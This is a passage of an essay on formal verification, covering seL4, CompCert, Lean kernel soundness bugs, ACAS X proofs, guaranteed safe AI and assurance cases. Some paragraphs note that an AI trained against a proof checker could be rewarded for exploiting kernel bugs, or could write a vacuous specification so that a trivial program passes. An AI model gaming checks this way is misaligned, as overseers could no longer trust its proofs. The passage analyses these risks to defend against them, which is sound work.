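The kernel of an operating system is the part with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can bring down everything else. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first machine-checked proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

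They described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation should do, a detailed design, and 8,700 lines of C. They then proved that the design refines the specification and that the C code refines the design. One description refines another if it allows only behaviour that the other also allows, so the C code cannot do anything that the specification rules out. Their model lets user programs do anything, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, and a user's program cannot subvert it with a buffer overflow attack.

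The seL4 proof is 200,000 lines long. It took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Nine of the 20 went into general tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years.

Student projects and a port to another type of processor exposed 16 defects in the C code before the proof about it began in earnest. The proof exposed 144 more. Many were typos or misreadings of the design, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when there is no interrupt. Most of the code allowed for this, but one place in the code checked for a different value. The earlier proof about the design had led to some 500 changes to the design and specification, about half of them because of bugs.

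Even these programmers did not write correct code the first time. They made hundreds of mistakes, but they found them with a proof checker, so the only harm was some rework. The way they worked was few-shot reasoning, and the proof let them finish it before anyone had to depend on the kernel. Apollo's rehearsals did something similar for the Moon landing, but a proof covers every case its model allows, not just the situations that come up in a rehearsal.

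Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. They also acknowledge that the proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. According to Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified*, the group has since removed some of these assumptions by extending the proof to system initialisation and to the binary code that the processor runs, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The seL4 project still keeps test suites for its verified kernel, partly to exercise code that the proof assumes is correct.

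### Looking for bugs in proved software

Trusting the compiler was a large assumption in 2009. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct output (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from most of the others, that compiler was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

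One of these compilers was CompCert, much of which its developers had proved correct. The proof did not cover the front end, the part that reads the source code, and Yang and colleagues found six bugs there. One of them reversed the result when a compiled program compared −1 with 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers had relied on the next program in the chain to catch numbers over the limit, and it did.

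Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle end of every compiler they tested except CompCert. The middle end rewrites programs to make them run faster. Their search used about six years of processor time. CompCert's result is stronger evidence than most clean test results because they had designed Csmith mainly to find middle-end bugs, and it had found them in the other compilers. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to some of the front end, partly in response to their reports.

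In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has to keep them consistent when servers crash or messages go astray.

| Where the bugs lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network, disk and users | 11 | When the network delivered an old update twice, Chapar applied it again and overwrote newer data |
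| Specifications and checks | 2 | A check in a program using Chapar tested a condition that was always true at that point |
| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal could lead IronFleet's tools to pass an incorrect program |

None of the 16 bugs were in the protocols, the notoriously difficult rules by which the servers coordinate, although Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes, but the bugs were in much the same places as CompCert's.

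One bug closely resembles the one in binary search. In Verdi, one server leads and the others follow. When a follower that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the leader ran a function generated from verified code to build a long list of what the follower had missed. The function used up its available memory and crashed the leader, which the proof had not ruled out because it assumed a machine whose memory never runs out.

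Another bug was an omission from IronFleet's specification. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and users normally expect the system to carry it out only once. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not regard protection against duplicates as part of the property they were proving. Someone relying on the word "verified" could still have wrongly assumed that the proof covered it.

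Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that generalises this trick. It disables pieces of a program one at a time and checks whether verification then fails. If verification still succeeds, the specification probably omits whatever that piece was for. Li and colleagues applied the same idea by removing the hidden requirement from the car wash question to see whether a model's answer would change.

### A compression program that AI agents wrote and proved

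The seL4 proof took 20 person-years of skilled work. In 2026, ten AI agents working without human help wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy this theorem, so lean-zip needed other evidence. It has further proofs about the compression method, and it passed zlib's test suite.

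*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The experimenter removed all the theorems and documentation, then had an agent running Anthropic's model Claude attack the program. The removal was meant to keep the agent from learning that the code was verified and giving up. The agent used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. In about 19 hours it ran the program 105,823,818 times and found no memory errors in the application code.

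By the rule of three from the previous section, that many clean runs would rule out a memory error rate above about one in 35 million for inputs of this kind, provided the runs were independent. The theorems only partly explain this result. Lean already prevents many of the memory errors common in C, and Claude's assessment of the code attributed its safety to Lean's type system. The experiment is better evidence about memory safety than about whether lean-zip always compresses correctly.

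The agent found two bugs. The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no specification or proof. This code reads the size of a compressed file from the archive and sets aside that much memory without checking whether the size is plausible. A 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) makes the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the listed size first.

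The second bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on, including proved ones. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and tries to read an enormous amount of data into them, which can overwrite other memory. Bloch had described the same kind of overflow in binary search two decades earlier. The runtime bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

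### Bugs in the proof checker

A bug in the runtime can make a proved program misbehave. A soundness bug in a proof assistant's kernel is worse in one respect, because it can make a false theorem look proved. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026) for 22 July, a malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the program could then prove any theorem. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest.

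Ramana Kumar discovered the second, and this one did get past comparator. It involved definitions of new kinds of object, which Lean users write by listing the ways to build them. A number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of a number. A definition can be nested, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees, and it can have a phantom parameter, a label that doesn't affect what the object contains. According to the 28 July release notes from Lean (2026), the kernel did not fully handle definitions with both features and bypassed its own checks, so a malicious program could again prove anything.

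Both sets of notes describe deliberate attacks. An honest mathematician would probably not write such a proof by accident, so the bugs cast little doubt on most existing theorems. They matter more when a proof's author has a strong incentive to get it accepted by any means.

Independent checkers offer some protection. In a 2026 talk, Lean's developers listed the main kernel, written in C++, and three others, nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn. They also described a public site where anyone can submit another. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one must be wrong, so comparing them can reveal a bug that running one alone would not. Nanoda did not have the second July bug, but it had a different one. Kumar wrote a single proof that exploited both bugs, and both kernels accepted it.

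The lesson is similar to the one about backup programs in the previous section. Two kernels with unrelated bugs are very unlikely to accept the same false proof by chance. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, although Knight and Leveson had found many coinciding failures in their experiment. An attacker, however, can look for one bug in each kernel and combine them, so each extra kernel adds to his work without multiplying the odds against him. An error in the logic that all the kernels implement would affect them all. Proving the kernel correct would not remove the problem, because that proof would also need a checker, and a system of this kind cannot prove its own soundness.

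### Does a proof need readers?

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) is the best-known attack on formal verification. It argues that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining it to colleagues, reworking it in their own terms, generalising it and using it elsewhere, which brings out the errors, and not by checking a chain of formal steps. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. The paper argues that a program's verification never gets this scrutiny because it is too long and tedious for anyone to read, so people can only take it on faith or reject it.

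Real programs such as seL4 and CompCert have been formally verified, contrary to De Millo and colleagues' prediction that a verifier for real programs would never print the word "VERIFIED". Nobody needs to read 200,000 lines of proof if a small program can check them all. The four-colour theorem also has a machine-checked proof, which Trustworthy Systems puts at about 60,000 lines.

Machine checking can also help when people struggle to check a proof through the social process. The mathematician Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof of one of his theorems and still had small doubts, so in 2020 he challenged others to formalise it. A team led by Johan Commelin did so in Lean and needed only minor corrections. Lean's developers say the team managed this without fully understanding the proof. More than 750 people have contributed to Lean's shared library of mathematics, which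 contains over 270,000 theorems, although De Millo and colleagues had also predicted that no community could form around verifications.

Other parts of the 1979 argument have held up better. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, and no proof can cover the step of turning that idea into a formal specification. IronFleet's missing requirement is an example. They also warned that a small change to a program could require a completely new verification. The evidence from seL4 is mixed. Adding one simple operation took a day, and adjusting the proof took less than a week. Adding interrupts and a new way of managing memory required up to two person-years of re-verification, about a third of all the verification effort until then.

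They also worried that programmers who believed a program could not fail would leave out the safeguards against failure, which they called the Titanic effect. Several of Verdi's bugs resemble this, since its servers crashed when they received half a message or found an incomplete record on disk, but nobody has shown that confidence in the proof caused them.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on verification, replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that year. He later wrote that the paper made some excellent observations but framed the debate as a choice between sensible engineering without verification and a wildly unrealistic version of verification. He admitted that quite a few people had supported the unrealistic version.

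Trust in the checker is still partly social. People trust Lean's kernel because many of them use it, some write competing checkers, and others try hard to break it. Examining this one program, on which all the proofs depend, is a much better use of their attention than reading every proof.

### Can a checker stand in for examples?

Zhu claims that people have too few examples to train AI systems to reason better than people do. This claim is weakest in mathematics, where a proof checker can replace those examples. A system can attempt a theorem thousands of times, keep the proofs the checker accepts, train on them and move on to harder theorems. It needs statements to prove but no human-written proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way from attempts at millions of problems, and in 2024 it solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

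Such a system is therefore not limited to what human proofs can teach it, as it might be if it could only imitate them. It also does not have to be well calibrated, because even if it is wrong 999 times in 1,000, its users can rely on the one proof that passes the kernel's check. That check provides the well-founded confidence that Zhu's definition requires, whoever or whatever produced the proof.

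Progress since then has been quick. In their talk, Lean's developers described how Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify a safety check built into Move, a language for financial contracts. The work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies, one of which took him two days. The lean-zip agents had worked with less guidance, though on a well-understood compression format. SymCrypt's developers at Microsoft, who also use Lean for their cryptographic library, say they can now verify code faster than they can write it.

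Training a system against a proof checker creates a new risk, because the system gets the same reward for exploiting a bug in the kernel as for finding a valid argument. It also makes far more attempts than a person trying to cheat would. AI systems are already good at finding such bugs, as the first July bug and the one in the Lean runtime show. When proofs come from a system trained this way, it therefore matters more to run several independent kernels and keep untrusted code away from all of them.

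The kernel also cannot check whether a theorem was worth proving. If an AI system writes both the specification and the program, it can require only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order, then write a program that always returns an empty list. The proof will pass, and a person who does not read the specification carefully will not notice the problem. Where a checker exists, precise statements of what people want are now scarcer than examples of good reasoning.

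Zhu's claim was about zero-shot reasoning in general, so success in mathematics does not refute it. Training a system on Mars landings in the same way would require a formal definition of a safe landing, and a description of the spacecraft and Mars accurate enough for proofs based on it to hold during the actual landing.

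## Can a plan for the physical world be verified before it is carried out?

A proof that a Mars landing is safe would have to show that every path allowed by the equations for the spacecraft's motion ends safely. People have proved similar things about several physical systems, including one that tells airline pilots how to avoid a collision. Such a proof is reliable only if its equations are accurate enough, so the main question is how anyone could know that they are.

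### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed general proposal comes from AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that combine three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

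Suppose an AI system controls how much water a dam releases. In the world model, the reservoir gains between 0 and 2 metres of water each day and loses whatever the system releases. The specification is that the level never exceeds 50 metres. The engineers add a rule that the system must release at least 2 metres on any day that begins with the level above 45 metres. If the level starts at 47 metres or lower, it can never rise above 47, because it gains at most 2 metres on a day that begins at 45 or below, and the release at least cancels the inflow on a day that begins between 45 and 47. This proves that the specification is met with 3 metres to spare, however the AI system chooses its releases the rest of the time.

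The proof assumes that no more than 2 metres of water flow in per day, but a bad enough storm would exceed that. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include this kind of uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If inflow exceeds 2 metres on one day in 10,000, the dam is guaranteed at least a 96% chance of staying safe for a year, but only 69% for ten years. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model list everything people might do and the verifier show that the specification holds in every case.

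They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics (4) |
| Specification (0 to 7) | Human judges' intuitions (1) | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties (3) | Everything people might want, in all contexts (7) |
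| Verifier (0 to 10) | Improvised tests (1) | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure (9) |

Level 5, the top level for world models, means using no model and proving that the specification holds in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Levels can also differ within one system, with a stricter model for its sensors than for the people around it. The dam has a level 3 specification and a proof short enough to read, which is level 10 for a verifier. Its weakest component is the world model, which a better proof would not improve.

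Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that only proof can guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, because even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They want computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and similar controls on drones and on machines that make DNA. They think that if no proof of a system's safety exists, a malicious AI will very probably find the weakness.

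A correct proof holds against everyone, however intelligent, and is easy to check, though the checker could have a bug. But the proof only shows what is impossible in the model, not in the physical system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which the usual mathematical description of memory does not allow. Following Tegmark and Omohundro, Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the proofs down to the physics of the chip and designing hardware that reveals tampering. This would deal with Rowhammer, but the next attack could use an effect that the more detailed model also omits.

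### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, has put £59 million into developing this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would check the AI system's outputs before anyone acted on them. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications. One team was writing safety specifications for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid.

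The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so it was no longer worth spending £18 million to train specialised ones. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme. Her programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), also attributes the change to a lower chance of international agreement on a gatekeeper in the time available.

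The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a call that opened in September 2026 invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack the software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. She still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the programme ends in 2027.

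The change postpones the hardest test of the original idea, although a failed trial was not among ARIA's reasons for making it. A model of a program can be nearly exact because a program is already a formal object, whereas a model of a power grid has to include weather, wear and millions of customers.

### A collision-avoidance system

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration has developed a successor, ACAS X, which looks up its advice in an enormous table. A computer produced the table by weighing the probability of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the developers to find out when the advice is provably safe.

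They could not apply their proof methods directly to the table. Doing so would have meant considering at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021). Instead, for each piece of advice, they worked out a "safe region" of positions and speeds from which following the advice always avoids a collision. They proved that the regions have this property, then compared them with the table.

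A collision here means that another aircraft, the intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For two aircraft flying head-on, three equations describe the motion:

r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a.

The horizontal distance r shrinks at a constant closing speed r_v. The intruder's relative height h falls as the pilot's aircraft climbs at relative speed v, and v changes with the acceleration a she chooses.

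Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes that she accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared. If she reacts at once, then after t seconds, once she has reached the required speed, she has climbed at least

25t − 25²/(2 × 8.04) ≈ 25t − 39 feet.

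This passes 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. So at a closing speed of 800 knots, the advice is safe if the aircraft are more than about 1.3 nautical miles apart when she receives it. Jeannin and colleagues derived similar formulas for all speeds and heights and nearly all the advice ACAS X can give.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, set out the theorem in full, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) condenses it to a line much like this one:

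(constants valid ∧ safe) → [((advice; ?safe ∪ skip); accelerate; move)*] no collision.

The part before the arrow requires the encounter to begin in a safe region. The brackets mean "after every possible run of". In each round, ACAS X either issues new advice, which must be safe at that moment, or keeps the old advice. The pilot then picks any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft move according to the equations. The star allows any number of rounds. The theorem therefore covers infinitely many flights. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and describes a way to generate formulas for the safe regions automatically.

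A more realistic version of the model gives the pilot up to five seconds to react. During that time she may accelerate up or down at up to a third of gravity. In the example above, this assumption makes an enormous difference to how early the advice has to come:

| What the pilot does | Warning needed | Distance at 800 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | 5.6 seconds | 1.3 nautical miles |
| Flies level for 5 seconds, then complies | 10.6 seconds | 2.4 nautical miles |
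| Dives for 5 seconds, then complies | 29.7 seconds | 6.7 nautical miles |

The model has to allow for pilots who dive when told to climb, although few would. Allowing for more behaviour makes the theorem apply to more real flights, but it also shrinks the safe regions, so the theorem proves less of the table's advice safe.

When Jeannin and colleagues compared the regions with the table, they found that parts of it were provably safe. They also found counterexamples, where following the table's advice could lead to a collision, and reported them to the developers. A mismatch does not prove that ACAS X would fail, because the original regions require advice to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, whereas the real system can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. In 2016 they added regions for advice that is acceptable as long as later advice can still correct it, and found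 more unexpected behaviour. The proof also helped engineers find faults in the design before pilots depended on it, much as the seL4 proof had done for the kernel.

To prove the theorem, Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the sensors report positions and speeds perfectly, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. The last assumption fails if the intruder has its own collision-avoidance system and reacts. The comparison with the table left out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is close.

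The pilot might not comply at all, and a theorem that assumes pilots obey the system does not apply in that case. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions, and one crew followed the controller.

Cleaveland and colleagues later stopped assuming that the intruder flies straight and modelled it as an opponent in a game. The intruder may manoeuvre in any way within limits on its acceleration, and they proved that from certain positions the pilot always has a response that avoids a collision. They still needed the limits because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. Engineers can check these limits against what aircraft can physically do, whereas the assumption of straight flight is often false.

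### From the model to the world

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith set out the basic objection to all such proofs in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He begins with an incident in October 1960, when an American radar system in Greenland detected the rising Moon and reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The system could have met its specification perfectly and still made this mistake, because its designers had not thought to include the Moon. Smith argues that every program acts on the real world using a model that leaves things out. Logicians have a detailed theory of how statements relate to models, but nobody has a comparable theory of how models relate to the world.

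James Fetzer, also a philosopher, drew a harsher conclusion in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a mathematical object, but a program running on a physical machine is a chain of causes and effects, which they can only learn about by observing machines. He therefore thought it was impossible in principle to verify a program in the sense of guaranteeing its performance. His article provoked furious letters, and defenders of verification objected that they had never claimed a proof could make a machine infallible.

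Smith and Fetzer are right that no proof can establish its own physical assumptions. But this is true of all applied mathematics, and engineers still learn a lot from calculations about bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after engineers had a deeper theory. Better materials and lessons from the collapses presumably contributed to the improvement too.

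A proof also lets engineers test a new plan's assumptions instead of trying the plan, which would otherwise be the only way to get direct evidence that it works. The assumptions may be familiar even when the plan is new. For example, engineers can learn how quickly pilots respond or how hard an airliner can climb without staging thousands of near-collisions. This is the most valuable thing a proof can do for zero-shot reasoning, because it lets experience with old situations support confidence in a new one. A proof helps less when the assumptions are also new, as they would be for someone who has to land on Mars after watching Earth for a day.

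Andrew Dickson applied the objection to AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs about physical systems are at best guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. The most worrying threats involve biology and human behaviour, which he thinks are far too complex to model accurately enough. Even a good model needs precise measurements of the starting conditions. He also pointed out that a proof about a machine is little use to someone who can't inspect it.

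Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept some of this. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells which people have to observe. For some threats, their framework offers a narrower guarantee, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. This proof is feasible because it requires only comparing sequences, not modelling the human body, but the machine might still make a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

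They make two more general replies. One is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make them accurate. The other is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a verifier needs a model good enough to rule out every harmful plan, whereas an attacker only needs one good enough to find a single plan that works, and can correct mistakes along the way.

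### How much an imperfect model costs

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to put a number on the objection in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which concerns arguments that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a proof gives a plan a one in a billion chance of failing. The model behind it has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the plan fails one time in ten. The overall risk is

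10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. This is 100,000 times the risk stated in the proof. As in Strigini's calculation about new airliners, almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong, so a stronger proof would barely help. Making the model ten times less likely to be wrong would cut the risk to about one in 100,000.

The formula is a basic law of probability, so only the numbers put into it can be disputed. Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately for errors in the background theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculation. A proof assistant removes nearly all the errors in calculation, but it doesn't address the kind of error that affected Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. Its designers assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it reacted, and the explosion was about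 two and a half times as powerful as predicted.

Engineers cannot derive from the proof the one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is wrong. If they have used that type of model many times, they can estimate the chance from how often earlier ones turned out to be wrong. For a new type, they have to rely on judgement, which then determines almost the whole answer.

### When to trust an abstraction

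Every world model is an abstraction, a description that leaves out most of the detail. The model of the dam reduces a reservoir to one number, the water level. Dalrymple and colleagues call an abstraction sound if it allows for everything the detailed system can do. If an event is proved impossible in a sound abstraction, it is also impossible in the detailed system. A sound abstraction may also allow events that could not really occur, which makes it cautious but does not invalidate such proofs.

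The dam's model is unsound if wind can pile water up against the wall, because the water there can then rise by more than 2 metres in a day even if the inflow alone wouldn't raise it that much. Proving that an abstraction is sound requires a more detailed formal description to compare it with, then a reason to trust that description, and so on down to fundamental physics. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objects that a safety proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is extremely accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. The more pressing difficulty is that nobody can simulate a reservoir, let alone a power grid, atom by atom.

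John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study the theory of agents, approach abstraction differently in *Natural Latents* (2025). They ask which abstractions different reasoners are bound to share. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Suppose two gauges stand at opposite ends of the reservoir. The water level is a natural latent for them if it meets two conditions:

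- Mediation: once the level is known, one gauge's reading gives no further information about the other's, because the remaining differences are only local ripples.
- Redundancy: either gauge on its own is enough to work out the level.

Suppose an AI system predicts the gauges just as well using a different set of hidden variables, M, which also accounts for everything the two readings have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that M must contain the level. Once M is known, the two readings are independent, but each still gives the level, and the two values always match. Independent values can always match only if neither can vary, so M must fix the level.

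Real gauges meet the conditions only approximately. Let ε be the information that the readings still share once M is known, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the uncertainty about the level that remains after reading each gauge alone. The uncertainty about the level once M is known is then at most ε + ε₁ + ε₂, which is small when the departures from the conditions are small.

This is useful for writing specifications. If people write a rule about the water level, and the level is a natural latent, then any AI system that models the gauges in this way has a matching quantity inside it, even if it learned the model by itself. The theorem does not show how to find that quantity. It also assumes that the person and the AI system make the same predictions about the gauges, but those predictions could be wrong. For example, if neither has seen the reservoir in a strong wind, both may treat it as having a single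 level, even though the wind can push the water higher at one end.

That failure would at least be visible, because the gauge readings would start to conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system for signs that its world model is inaccurate and switching to a simpler backup if any appear. This works for a dam that can open all its gates, but a spacecraft halfway through its descent to Mars may have no safe alternative left if the atmosphere turns out to be thinner than expected.

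### Assurance cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries can already combine proofs with evidence that the proofs apply, using an assurance case, or safety case. This is a structured argument that divides a main claim, such as "this aircraft system is acceptably safe", into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. For ACAS X, one branch could contain the theorem about safe regions and another the comparison with the table. Simulator records could support the claim about pilots' reaction times, and flight tests the claim about sensors. Somebody would still have to judge whether pilots in an emergency behave as they do in a simulator.

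Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried out Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Assessors first check that the main claim would follow if all the smaller ones were true. They then look for defeaters, specific reasons why part of the argument might be wrong, and either answer each one or change the system. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to join this search, because developers have blind spots about their own work. Finally, assessors estimate how likely each part is to hold and combine the estimates.

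One way to calculate confidence in a case's conclusion is to multiply the probabilities that each part is correct, which assumes that the parts are independent. Another is to add up the doubts about each part and subtract the total from 100%, which gives a safe lower limit on confidence even if the parts are not independent. Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a fragment of a case that an AI system could not help criminals carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, and to be 95% confident in its conclusion they needed 99.3% confidence in each. Multiplying gives 0.993⁷ ≈ 95.2%, and subtracting the doubts gives 100% − 7 × 0.7% = 95.1%. A case with 100 parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

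Even 95% confidence that the argument is sound can leave a significant risk, according to the formula from Ord and colleagues. If the system fails one time in ten when the argument is unsound, the overall risk is at least 5% × 10%, or one in 200, however strong the proofs inside the case are.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might raise confidence in it. This helps to the extent that the arguments don't share a mistake, which is as hard to establish here as it is for backup programs. They also suggest making weaker claims, which are easier to support, such as that losses above a certain size have at most a certain probability.

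The estimates for the individual parts are often the least certain in the case. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts who give probabilities and then revise them, so that others could repeat the process and see the reasoning. Being repeatable doesn't make the estimates accurate, however. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that the most serious risks would require.

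## What can be learned without experiment?

Somebody has to learn a world model from observation before anyone can check a plan against it. This is very hard in one of Zhu's tasks, where the reasoner has to land a spacecraft on Mars after observing Earth for a single day. A better reasoner learns more from the same observations, but the observations limit what any reasoner could know.

### One day of watching Earth

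The difficulty depends largely on what information the reasoner has during the day. If it can read our libraries, it gets the results of centuries of experiments, which people have already used to land spacecraft on Mars. The task is much harder if it has to work out physics from what it sees.

A day of observation could reveal a surprising amount. A reasoner could learn the strength of gravity at Earth's surface from falling objects, and Earth's size from the way ships drop below the horizon. If it has guessed the right law of gravitation, it can combine these to work out Earth's pull at any distance. If it also has a telescope, it can watch Phobos, a moon of Mars that completes an orbit in under eight hours, and work out the strength of Mars's gravity from the size and duration of that orbit.

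The Martian atmosphere is harder to learn about from a distance, and the design of a heat shield and parachute depends on how dense it is. In the 1950s, after astronomers had observed Mars through telescopes for more than three centuries, a widely used estimate put the surface pressure at 85 millibars, about a twelfth of Earth's. In 1965 the Mariner 4 probe sent radio signals through the atmosphere as it passed behind the planet, and they indicated a pressure of only about 4 to 7 millibars. A lander with a parachute designed for the earlier figure would have hit the ground far too fast.

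Better reasoning would have helped. Astronomers had estimated the pressure partly from how the atmosphere scattered sunlight, but dust scatters sunlight too. A spectrum recorded in 1963 had already pointed to a much lower value. A perfect reasoner in the 1950s would have given a very wide range instead of 85 millibars. That range would have been well calibrated but would not have given engineers the high confidence that zero-shot reasoning requires.

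### How much evidence it takes to find a theory

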